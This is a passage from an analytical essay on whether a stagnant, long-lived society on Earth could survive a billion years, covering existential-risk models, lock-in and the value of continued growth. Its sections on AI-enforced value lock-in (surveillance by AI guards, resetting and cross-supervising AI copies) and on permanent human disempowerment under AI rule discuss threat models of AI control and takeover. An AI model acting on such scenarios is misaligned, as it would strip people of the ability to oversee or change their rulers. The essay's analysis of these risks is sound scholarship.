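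The Sun limits how long a society could last on Earth, because it brightens by roughly 10% every billion years. In about a billion years, Earth may be too hot for oceans. Plants could struggle to survive before then, as carbon dioxide becomes scarce. A society with hundreds of millions of years' notice might build a sunshade in space, but it would have to maintain the shade for as long as it wanted to stay on Earth.

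### Weapons, war and decay

Human activity is probably a greater danger than volcanoes. In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that today's risk of a man-made existential catastrophe is about 0.1% a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. Some estimates are higher. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six, or about 0.18% a year. At that rate, the running example would last about 550 years on average, and its people would have a life expectancy of about 400 years (own calculation).

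A society that stops inventing still has the weapons it already invented. In the running example, doctors also know enough biology to stop ageing, and some of that knowledge would probably help someone engineer a pathogen. About 7 million billion people would be born over a billion years. If any of them could end civilisation alone, it would have at least an even chance of surviving that long only if each person's chance of ending it were below about 1 in 10 million billion (own calculation).

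Governments could also destroy the society in a war. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again. They expect that a catastrophe would eventually happen if the world kept repeating that century.

Decay is harder to estimate. A static society still has to train engineers, guard laboratories and replace worn-out machines, and remember why it does so. The Catholic Church has lasted about 2,000 years, or 1/500,000 of a billion years. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today to reduce risk will still have successors in millions of years. Long lives might help, since people who remember the last disaster would be around for longer, but a billion years is about 700,000 lifetimes of 1,400 years.

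But a society could recover from some collapses. If it broke down every 100,000 years and took 1,000 years to rebuild, it would still spend 99% of its time in good order (own calculation, with invented figures). On the total view, being able to recover may therefore be almost as good as never collapsing, though the people who lived during the 1,000 bad years would still suffer.

### Aliens

Soares thinks that a humanity without superintelligence would eventually lose out to aliens. If life rarely evolves, he argues, humanity could have appeared at any time when the universe had the right chemistry. If life evolves easily, expansionist species will sooner or later occupy most of the universe, so any other species must evolve independently before they take the space. Humanity seems to have appeared fairly early, perhaps within about a billion years of the first opportunity. Soares takes this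 as weak to moderate evidence that aliens are common.

He guesses that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, and puts the odds at 4 to 1 that aliens, or AI systems they built, would eventually overpower us.

The evidence comes from only one planet, and Soares describes his numbers as very rough. The running example doesn't quite fit his scenario because advanced AI brought it about, so its defenders might have a superintelligence of their own. But they would have only one planet and technology that had stopped advancing, against a civilisation that might have been growing for 100 million years.

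Even if Soares is right, aliens are a smaller threat than most of the others. If there is an 80% chance that they arrive at some point during the billion years, with the same chance each year until they do, the running example would still last about 500 million years on average (own calculation). That is 500 times as long as it would last with natural risk at Ord's rate. This assumes that the aliens' arrival would end it, but they might be kind.

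### Is it safer to stop inventing?

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have tried to ban glass and batteries, but many cities would have been destroyed before the bans took effect. Luckily, a real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

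Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no global authority can reliably solve worldwide problems, and at least a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" includes events that kill 15% of the world's population. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

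If some undiscovered technology would by default destroy the civilization that invents it, a society that stops inventing will never discover it. This is the best argument for stopping, but it works only if people stop in time. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability can end when someone invents an affordable defence. A society that stopped after inventing a weapon but before inventing the defence against it would stay vulnerable for as long as it remembered how to make the weapon.

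MacAskill makes a similar point in the chapter on stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes. Climbing is dangerous, but a climber who stays put will tire and fall, so the only safety is at the top. The comparison assumes that there is a top. If every advance brings a new danger as bad as the last, further progress won't make humanity safer.

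Economists call the danger of having a technology "state risk" and the danger of introducing one "transition risk". Suppose ten further inventions each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe when people first try them, and no risk afterwards. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten is about 90%, however quickly it makes them. If it stops after five, the chance is 95%. Now suppose instead that existing weapons carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year until someone invents a defence. The chance of survival is 82% if the defence takes 200 years and 90% if it takes 100. If nobody ever invents it, the weapons will eventually destroy civilisation (own calculations, with invented figures).

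### Models in which growth brings safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) gives a reason to expect that risk will eventually fall. In its model, the yearly risk rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. As in Jones's model, people care less about extra consumption and more about survival as they get richer, so they move workers and scientists into safety. Risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which some think pollution also follows. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, faster growth then raises the danger each year but shortens the dangerous period. But if growth adds danger much faster than safety spending can remove it, a catastrophe may be unavoidable.

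Aschenbrenner later summed up the result in *The Risks of Stagnation* with the words "it is stagnation that is risky".

The 2024 version, with Philip Trammell, treats technology as a source of risk. People can reduce the risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. In the simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today, rises for about 25 years, and then declines, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

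This good result holds only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough, which in Jones's model means γ must be above 1. If γ is 1 or less, people never become willing to sacrifice enough, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

The running example would gain little from this process unless it stopped growing very late. On the simulation's figures, growth would have to continue for about 3,700 years to bring the yearly risk down to 7 in 10 billion, and by then people would be consuming several trillion times as much as they do today (own calculation). It is hard to imagine 10 billion people on one planet consuming that much. A society that stopped growing once it was very comfortable would still be in considerable danger.

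However, these models score a path only by whether a catastrophe ever happens, so a society that ends after a billion years counts the same as one that ends next century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stopping at a low level of technology could make the expected time before a catastrophe arbitrarily long. In some versions of their model, where γ is below 1, faster growth can shorten civilisation's life expectancy.

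They also give an example in which safety improves over time, whatever happens to technology. This could happen in a static society if its laws and habits kept improving. If its risk of destroying itself began at 0.1% a year, fell to a quarter of that after one century, to a ninth after two and so on, it would have about a 90% chance of never doing so (own calculation). So technological stagnation doesn't make ruin inevitable if people keep getting better at managing the technology they have.

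Another objection is that the original model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, made to maximise people's wellbeing. A reader's comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* attributes this criticism to Carl Shulman. Real governments compete, and each would like the others to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

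### Later versions

The newest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), combines the risk of having technologies (state risk) with the risk of introducing them (transition risk). It finds that the safest growth rate is usually above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the paper's explanation that rushing raises transition risk if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one at a time, while going slowly prolongs state risk.

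Suppose humanity needs 100 more advances to become safe. Existing weapons carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year. New experiments add another 0.1% a year at a pace of one advance per year, and this added risk quadruples when the pace doubles. The total risk of catastrophe is 18% at one advance per year and 22% at either half or double that pace. If the advances stop, catastrophe is certain in the long run (own calculations, with invented figures). Slowing from two advances a year to one makes humanity safer in this example, although 2PM concludes that slowing down is usually a mistake.

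A temporary pause differs from a permanent stop. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which humanity should delay superintelligence as long as research reduces its risk by a larger percentage each year than the yearly risk from everything else. If that background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting is worthwhile while research cuts the risk from superintelligence by more than 0.1% of its current level each year.

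*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also finds that the timing of a pause matters. In its scenario, the best pause starts about nine months into development and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, if the limit on monthly risk is loose enough to allow a pause to start then. If the limit is tight, no starting date works. Two versions of the model let some risk continue after development is complete, as it probably would in the running example.

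*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes how the Kuznets curve could fail. If people fix the values of powerful AI systems before realising that growth is making the world more dangerous, the systems may underestimate the danger and never invest in safety. A society run by such systems could remain unsafe even after becoming very rich.

### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks people who believe the current risk is very high have no good reason to expect it to become very low. At a 20% risk per century, civilisation would last about four more centuries on average. For the running example to have an even chance of lasting its billion years, the yearly risk would have to fall by a factor of about 3 million (own calculation).

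Thorstad considers three ways this might happen. The first is that humanity becomes wiser, for example by uniting. A country with 5% of the world's people might ignore the other 95% when it decides how much to spend on safety. A united world would count everyone, but that would make safety at most twenty times as important to the decision. He considers this a substantial increase, but far too small.

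The second is the Kuznets curve. He objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's original model, whereas the people most worried about extinction mainly fear technologies such as AI and engineered pathogens. Safety research can also create new dangers, as with asteroid deflection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which technology drives the risk, answers his criticism. That model doesn't remove his worry that countries will spend too little on safety, which benefits everyone.

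The third is spreading to other planets, which would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. Thorstad doubts it would help much against a hostile superintelligence or a group determined to spread a pathogen, since either could probably reach Mars too.

These are good reasons not to take safety for granted, but they don't show that it is impossible. Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, which matters most for a society created by advanced AI. The possibility of safety also counts even if we aren't confident of it. If there is a 10% chance that the running example's yearly risk is only 7 in 10 billion, and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%, the society would last about 72 million years on average, within the billion-year limit (own calculation, with invented probabilities). Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% chance of the lower risk.

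### Defences that change the outcome

AI systems are the obvious way to defend a stable future. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably does what people want, could help countries avoid war and counter new bioweapons. It could also watch for asteroids without lapses in attention.

The defence system would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose three systems each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, and any one of them can protect the world while engineers repair the others. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same year is 1 in a billion, which is nearly good enough. If the systems are copies of the same AI and share a flaw, the chance could be close to 1 in 1,000 (own calculation). Using different designs would reduce this risk, provided the systems did not fight each other.

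Such systems might also have to watch everyone. Bostrom suggests milder measures for some dangers, such as background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it. But he thinks a general ability to deal with weapons that anyone could build would require constant surveillance of the whole world. A reader commenting on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, and that he also discusses the dangers of such surveillance.

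People under constant surveillance could still be healthy and rich, but whoever controlled the surveillance could oppress them for a very long time. Even the ban on new technology might require such surveillance, since curious people with a thousand years to work on inventions would be hard to stop.

A second home beyond Earth could protect humanity better from natural disasters. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, each with a 1 in a million chance per year of a disaster that kills everyone there, and survivors on one can resettle the other within 1,000 years. If the disasters are independent, humanity would last about 500 million years on average instead of 1 million (own calculation). A few hundred thousand people on the second planet might be enough if they could run their own industry and eventually repopulate Earth.

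Even this small settlement would break the running example's rule that everyone lives on Earth, although the total population could stay at 10 billion. Settlements around other stars would offer better protection against man-made threats, because people would have years of warning before a danger reached them. But it would be difficult to keep those settlements small or to stop people there from inventing things.

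The people in the running example could instead keep everyone on Earth and allow only defensive research. They would then have to decide what counts as defence, which would be hard because developing vaccines and developing bioweapons require much of the same knowledge.

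## Whether it could still be changed

Constant surveillance, AI guards and a ban on most research would all help the running example last, but they could also stop its people from ever changing it. Yet a society can be safe and still open to change. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman call a feature of society stable if it will very probably persist for a very long time. They point out that a society can be stable against everything except a few kinds of change that people endorse, such as change through voting or moral reflection.

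Suppose that in one version of the running example, a two-thirds vote can lift the ban on new technology. In a second version, AI systems enforce the ban forever, however people vote. The same people could lead the same lives in both versions for thousands of years, but only the second involves lock-in, which means that a feature of society will last for a very long time and nobody can realistically change it.

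A future can be locked in even if someone still has the power to change it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that a ruler might be able to change society but never do it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define a feature as locked in at a given moment if its long-run future was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. They admit that this definition treats one person's rash decision the same as the settled opinion of a thoughtful society that would still listen to new arguments.

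### How AI could fix a society's values

Rulers who wanted their values to outlive them have always had to rely on successors, who often wanted something else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could change this.

The rulers would start by storing their goals exactly. A written constitution leaves too much out. The Bible, for example, doesn't cover later technologies, and nobody can now ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought of them. An AI system could discuss thousands of hard cases with the founders and then rule on new ones. Engineers can protect it from copying errors by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority.

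Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of going wrong each year, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with five, about once in 100,000. With 51 copies and a check every year, the chance that the majority is ever wrong for any bit in a system of a million billion bits over a billion years is about 1 in 50 trillion (own calculation, with an invented error rate). An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the copies would have to be kept far apart.

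AI systems would then have to carry out the goals. Whether they would is less certain, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. But the rulers would have an easier version of this problem to solve. Human-level AI would be enough, and rulers who already dominated the world could ban less reliable systems and test their own for as long as they liked.

An AI system's values might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the rulers could regularly reset it to an earlier state, or have copies that had learned less supervise copies that had learned more. They could also restart the original system to settle hard cases, which MacAskill compares to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. If an argument kept changing the AI systems' views, the rulers could ban it. In the extreme case, they could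 halt philosophy and technology so that no new questions arose for the AI systems to settle.

The running example is already partway to lock-in, since its people have stopped inventing and stopping progress makes lock-in easier. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay the same on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be enough to achieve this.

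Finally, the rulers would have to prevent disruption. Scattered copies could survive most disasters, and if loyal AI systems did all the essential work, strikes and mutinies would achieve little. The rulers could also watch everybody if computing became cheap enough. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use. At that price, a full-time AI guard for each of 10 billion people would have cost about $880 trillion a year, far more than the world could pay. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, each guard would cost about $88 a year. Past estimates of how fast prices fall range from sixfold to 300-fold per decade, so that drop would take between 12 and 39 years (own calculations).

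### Would anyone do it, and would it work?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely or that the future depends heavily on what people do now. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought. But lock-in might take very little effort. Values could settle by themselves if people stopped dying of old age, technology stopped changing, and AI systems could serve any goal equally well.

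MacAskill adds that rulers could extend their power in stages, without planning for eternity at the start. They could use ten years in power to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the rulers have a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years, and that each period is twice as long as the last but half as risky. They would then have an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, they have a 6% chance of lasting a billion years, which takes 27 periods (own calculations).

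Dictators might also design the next generation to approve of them. They would then need little surveillance, and the population might be content. MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

The economist Robin Hanson is much more doubtful. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that things that never die can still change their values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep altering it and it tends to decay. Immortal beings might also compete with each other forever. He thinks a permanent takeover would require one AI system to get far ahead of all the others, which he considers unlikely.

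His examples show that survival alone doesn't preserve values. But no firm or city has been able to restart its founders and ask them what they wanted. Software also decays largely because the systems around it change, and those systems would change less in a society that had stopped inventing.

Hanson's point about competition is stronger, since the procedure starts with someone who already dominates the world. Unfortunately, the running example may well have someone like that, because rival powers would find it hard to maintain a worldwide ban on new technology and space travel for long without a common authority to enforce it.

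### Long lives and the turnover of opinion

Death has so far limited how long rulers stay in power and how long stubborn opinions last. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. In the running example, an ordinary human body would serve a dictator nearly as well, because they could easily live for centuries after taking power.

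Ending ageing would make little difference to most dictators today. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which estimates that it would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Even with the running example's low death rate, a ruler with a 5% yearly risk of overthrow would last about 20 years on average. If AI guards cut that risk to 0.1%, the average would rise to about 590 years (own calculations). Long lives are therefore much more dangerous politically once AI has made coups rare.

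Opinions also change as new generations replace old ones. In a stable population with 73-year lives, new people replace half the inhabitants in about 37 years. In the running example, this takes about 970 years (own calculation).

The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths win because their opponents die rather than change their minds. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61. It compared 3,076 small research areas where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar areas whose leading scientist was still alive.

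| Papers published in the area | Change after the scientist's death |
|---|---|
| By the scientist's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, counting only papers among the most cited 1% | +38% (own calculation from the published estimate) |
| All papers | +5.2%, but statistically uncertain |

Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the area before. Apparently they had preferred not to challenge somebody so famous. The dead scientists hadn't kept them out by controlling money or journals. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on the panels that assess grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three had edited journals.

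This is fairly good evidence that eminent people can hold back new approaches without trying to, but it doesn't show that they have to die for a field to move on. A society of 1,400-year lives could make leading scientists change fields every 50 years, which might have much the same effect. The newcomers' papers rarely overturned earlier work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organised differently, such as particle physics, and note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

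For the general public, the question is whether adults change their minds at all. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 survey questions about attitudes and behaviour that Americans answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. If people change their minds permanently, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If their views are fixed and their answers vary only temporarily, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

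One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If all the changes had been random, about 129 would have done so, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good. There was no lasting change on about 40% of the 183 questions, and on most of the rest, fewer than 1% of people changed their answers lastingly. On some questions, only people under about 30 showed any lasting change.

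In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) applied another method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence that people settle their views before adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six surveys that followed people for much longer, but found lasting changes in adults, though these were small compared with the differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much.

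Small changes could add up over very long lives. If 1% of people changed their minds about an issue every two years, only 22% would have done so after 50 years, but more than 99% would have after a thousand (own calculation). Surveys can't yet show whether the rate would fall as people aged or stay higher in people whose brains remained young.

Even settled adults can change their views quickly when public debate changes. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in people's answers to all six of their questions about gay rights, during years when many leading politicians changed their own positions. Long lives would probably slow moral change without stopping it, provided that people could still argue in public and remove their rulers.

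### Living well under AI rule

The permanent rulers might be AI systems. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argues that if AI development continues on its current path, humanity will probably survive and live well, but with no control over the wider world and only a tiny share of its resources. People make farm animals suffer because they get something out of them, but an advanced AI would have no use for humans and so no reason to exploit them. Keeping humans comfortable would take almost none of its resources, so it would need only slight goodwill, like the goodwill most people would feel towards a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Training on human writing might be enough to produce that.

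A sliver could be very large by human standards. One billionth of the reachable universe would contain about as many stars as the Virgo Supercluster (own calculation), with room for vastly more people than the running example. Nesov thinks people would still lose a great deal, because none of them could ever grow to match the strongest AI systems. Their lives would also have to end sooner than they otherwise would, as resources ran out in the extremely distant future.

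One reader objected that this outcome is fragile, because AI systems that valued people slightly less would let them die out, and systems that valued them slightly more would share power with them. Another reader cited a comparison by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. That light is about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, the same share as $45 out of $100 billion (own calculation), but billionaires don't give $45 to everyone who could use it.

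Nesov replied that billionaires can't afford to solve every problem of that size, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. A third reader pointed out that people spend a little on endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be plenty. But endangered species can't choose how people preserve them, and humans might survive only as stored brain scans.

Nesov also concedes that a stingy AI could let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. People alive today would still have died, so someone with a person-affecting view needs assurance that those people will survive, not only that humanity will.

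If the AI systems are kinder than that, people alive today could get their 1,400 years under AI rule just as they could under a human government. How much worse AI rule would be for them depends on how much they value governing themselves. On the total view, the value of the outcome depends mostly on how the AI systems use the rest of the universe. If they fill it with happy minds, the outcome could be far better than the running example. On either view, people could not correct the arrangement if they had misjudged their rulers.

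### What the chance to change is worth

If a society has a probability p of changing, its expected score is (1 − p) times its score if it stays the same, plus p times the score of what it becomes. Common-sense utopia scored 0.0001 on a view with no limit on value and 0.8 on views with a limit, so those numbers can serve as low and high estimates of a permanent society's score.

People who rate the stable long-life future lowest have the most to gain from keeping it open to change. On the harsh verdict, its score is 0.0001, and a 10% chance of later reaching a future worth 0.5 raises that to 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.05, which is 500 times as high. On the generous verdict, its score is 0.8, and a 10% chance of reaching a best feasible future, worth 1, raises that only to 0.82.

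However, people who are free to improve their society could also ruin it. The table adds this possibility, using figures calculated for this report from invented probabilities.

| What might happen later | Harsh verdict | Generous verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.0001 | 0.80 |
| 10% chance of improvement | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 10% chance of improvement, 10% chance of extinction | 0.05 | 0.74 |
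| 10% chance of improvement, 10% chance of a future that scores −1 | −0.05 | 0.64 |

On the generous verdict, a future that can still change is better than a permanent one only if improvement is at least four times as likely as extinction. On the harsh verdict, it is better even if extinction is almost 5,000 times as likely as improvement (own calculations). If lasting oppression is as likely as improvement, the permanent version is better on both verdicts.

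Even a 10% chance of change over a billion years means a yearly chance of only about 1 in 10 billion (own calculation). So if the running example stays the same for that long, either it is locked in or every generation chooses to leave it alone. Lock-in seems much more likely.

A stable society that lasted only ten thousand years could be a stage on the way to something better. Waiting that long would lose little, because the reachable universe shrinks so slowly. But the society's people would have to guard against lock-in the whole time. As Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note, a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one.

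### The long reflection and viatopia

MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested using such a stage deliberately. In the "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what a good life is before doing anything irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote that it could be worth spending many centuries on this before settling other stars. The running example would suit this rather well, because its people are healthy and rich, and many of those who began the debate would live to see it end.

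MacAskill now prefers a broader idea he calls "viatopia", an intermediate state to aim for instead of a final one. Forethought describes it as a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably need abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and good ways to avoid war and make mutually beneficial deals. It should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win. It might not have to last long, since superintelligent AI could do a lot of thinking quickly.

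MacAskill contrasts viatopia with what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering, or fixing the most urgent problems one by one. He thinks we can't use that approach to decide whether to speed up AI for cures or slow it down for safety.

A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. On the harsh verdict, the running example would need about a 50% chance of eventually reaching the best future to qualify. On the generous verdict, it would qualify even if nobody could ever change it (own calculations). This is odd because a viatopia is meant to be a waystation, and it suggests that the definition should also require that the society remain free to change.

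Hanson objects that an authority strong enough to keep the world stable during a long debate could easily cause lock-in itself. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. MacAskill accepts part of the problem and calls it the "lock-in paradox", because people may have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything.

Hanson seems right that guards who can stop anyone from ending the debate can also end it themselves. MacAskill mentions an alternative, Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try out different ways of life and anyone can leave. The running example's 10 billion people could form 1,000 communities of 10 million, but somebody would still have to protect the right to leave.

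A reader of MacAskill's essay suggested never settling on a final answer, so that society stays open to something better. This is attractive, but some decisions can't be reversed later. For example, people couldn't call back settlers who had already reached another galaxy.

### Would free people agree on something better?

A chance to change is valuable only if people use it well. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would come to hold the right values and act on them, even in a free society with plenty of time to think.

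Nearly everyone already values health, wealth and freedom, which optimists can cite in their favour. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement, like the agreement between theories of wellbeing, may not last once resources are abundant. People also haven't thought about ethics for very long, and their views may diverge much more as they continue, just as two walkers who set out from the same place in different directions are close after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

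The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are some evidence that moral views improve over time, but people today approve of the changes that produced their own values, and they might have approved just as strongly of different changes. Many reforms also happened because the victims organised and protested. Chickens can't do this, and people could design digital minds that never complain.

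AI advisers could correct many factual mistakes and much bad reasoning. However, people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians tend to, or ignore advice they dislike. Wealth might make people more generous once they had bought everything they wanted for themselves, but the evidence so far is weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

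MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument doesn't depend on today's habits. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to come to agree. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

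This is a strong argument against exact agreement, but it matters less on easygoing views, which hold that a wide range of societies would be nearly as good as the best. On those views, people only need to agree roughly.

They might also do well by making deals, even if they never agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a common-sense utopia while a smaller group holds the total view. The majority could have the Milky Way and the smaller group all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill now estimates that if humanity survives, the future's expected value is between 5% and 10% of what it could be, up from under 1%.

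The people in the running example can't make that deal while they all stay on Earth, because one group can get more land only if another gives some up. If they could expand into space, a group that gave up the Milky Way would lose only one galaxy in several billion. To keep such a compromise possible, they must be able to lift the ban on expansion.

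## Whether continued growth would be better

The people in the running example could keep their population at 10 billion and still lift the ban on new technology. How much they would gain depends on what grows. Knowledge, wealth and the quality of life can grow separately, so a society can stop one and continue the others, though people often treat all three as a single thing called progress.

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill hoped for a "stationary state" in which wealth and population stopped growing. He argued that human improvement could continue, and that people might get better at the art of living once they stopped worrying about getting ahead. The running example is rather like this. Its economy stops growing soon after its technology does, but its people can go on learning mathematics and writing better songs. A society could also get richer without becoming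 any better to live in, if people spent the extra money on outdoing their neighbours.

### The case for never stopping

In *The Unlimited Horizon*, a 2025 essay in the Roots of Progress newsletter, Jason Crawford argues that people underestimate how much better life could get. Most people in 1800 were extremely poor by today's standards, but Crawford thinks they felt they were doing fine because they had food and shelter. He expects future students to be as horrified by our lives as we are by life in 1800, because we died in car crashes, cleaned our own homes and sometimes lost them to hurricanes.

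Crawford also rejects the idea of a finished society. He prefers what the writer Kevin Kelly calls "protopia", a state that is slightly better today than it was yesterday, to the unchanging ideal places that many traditions have imagined, such as the Greek Elysian Fields and the Chinese Peach-Blossom Spring. He would judge a society's health by its rate of improvement.

If we judged societies only by how much they improve, a miserable society whose wellbeing rose from 10 to 20 over a century would rank above a wonderful one that stayed at 90, yet nearly everyone would rather live in the second. Improvement matters mostly because of the wellbeing it leads to, and partly because people enjoy contributing to it.

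The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that problems are inevitable, because nobody can foresee them all and solutions create new ones, but that people can solve them by creating knowledge. A static society has stopped creating knowledge, so in his view it will eventually fail when it meets a new problem it can't solve. Deutsch also thinks societies stay static only by suppressing their members' creativity, which would make them bad places to live even if no such problem arose.

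The society in the running example is less vulnerable than the static societies of the past because it starts with enough knowledge to have cured every disease. But if a new fungus were killing their wheat, its people could work out exactly how and still be forbidden to make a new fungicide. New viruses would also keep evolving, so it would be hard to keep the society permanently free of disease while banning invention forever.

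Some fields might run out of new discoveries anyway. Crawford thinks AI might soon answer every question that is now open in mathematics. Mathematicians can always pose new questions, though, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent set of rules a computer could follow will settle all of them. Mathematics could therefore keep growing in the running example for as long as people cared about it. Physics and biology would probably slow down much sooner, because scientists in those fields often need new instruments.

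### Better minds

Curing disease only brings people up to normal health. Crawford would also like everyone to have exceptional strength, intelligence, memory, willpower and mood. He points out that an average person raised to the 99th percentile on all of these would be practically superhuman, even though some people already reach that level on each one.

He also hopes people might need less sleep. Someone who slept four hours a night instead of eight would be awake for an extra 233 years of a 1,400-year life (own calculation). But reducing the need for sleep may be difficult. Crawford cites a researcher who hoped to copy the genes of natural short sleepers and later decided that the link between those genes and sleep was spurious.

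Better minds might also have experiences far beyond ours. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom asks readers to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love or in conversation with friends, and to wonder why life can't always be like that. Holden Karnofsky quotes this passage in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* (2021) to show what the best second of a life might be worth.

People know from such moments that a human brain can feel much better than it usually does. This is some evidence that people with better brains could have much better lives, but it doesn't show that anybody could feel this way all the time. A person in constant ecstasy might not notice danger or care about a friend's grief. If engineers solved that problem, the future in the running example would look much worse by comparison, because its people stopped inventing before they could find the solution.

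### What money does for people who already have it

Wealth is easier to study than bliss. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) analysed 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults. Participants rated how they felt at that moment, from "very bad" to "very good", whenever their phones prompted them, typically three times a day for several weeks.

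Average happiness rose roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same small gain. The median person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the median person with $15,000, or about 1.2 points per doubling (own calculation).

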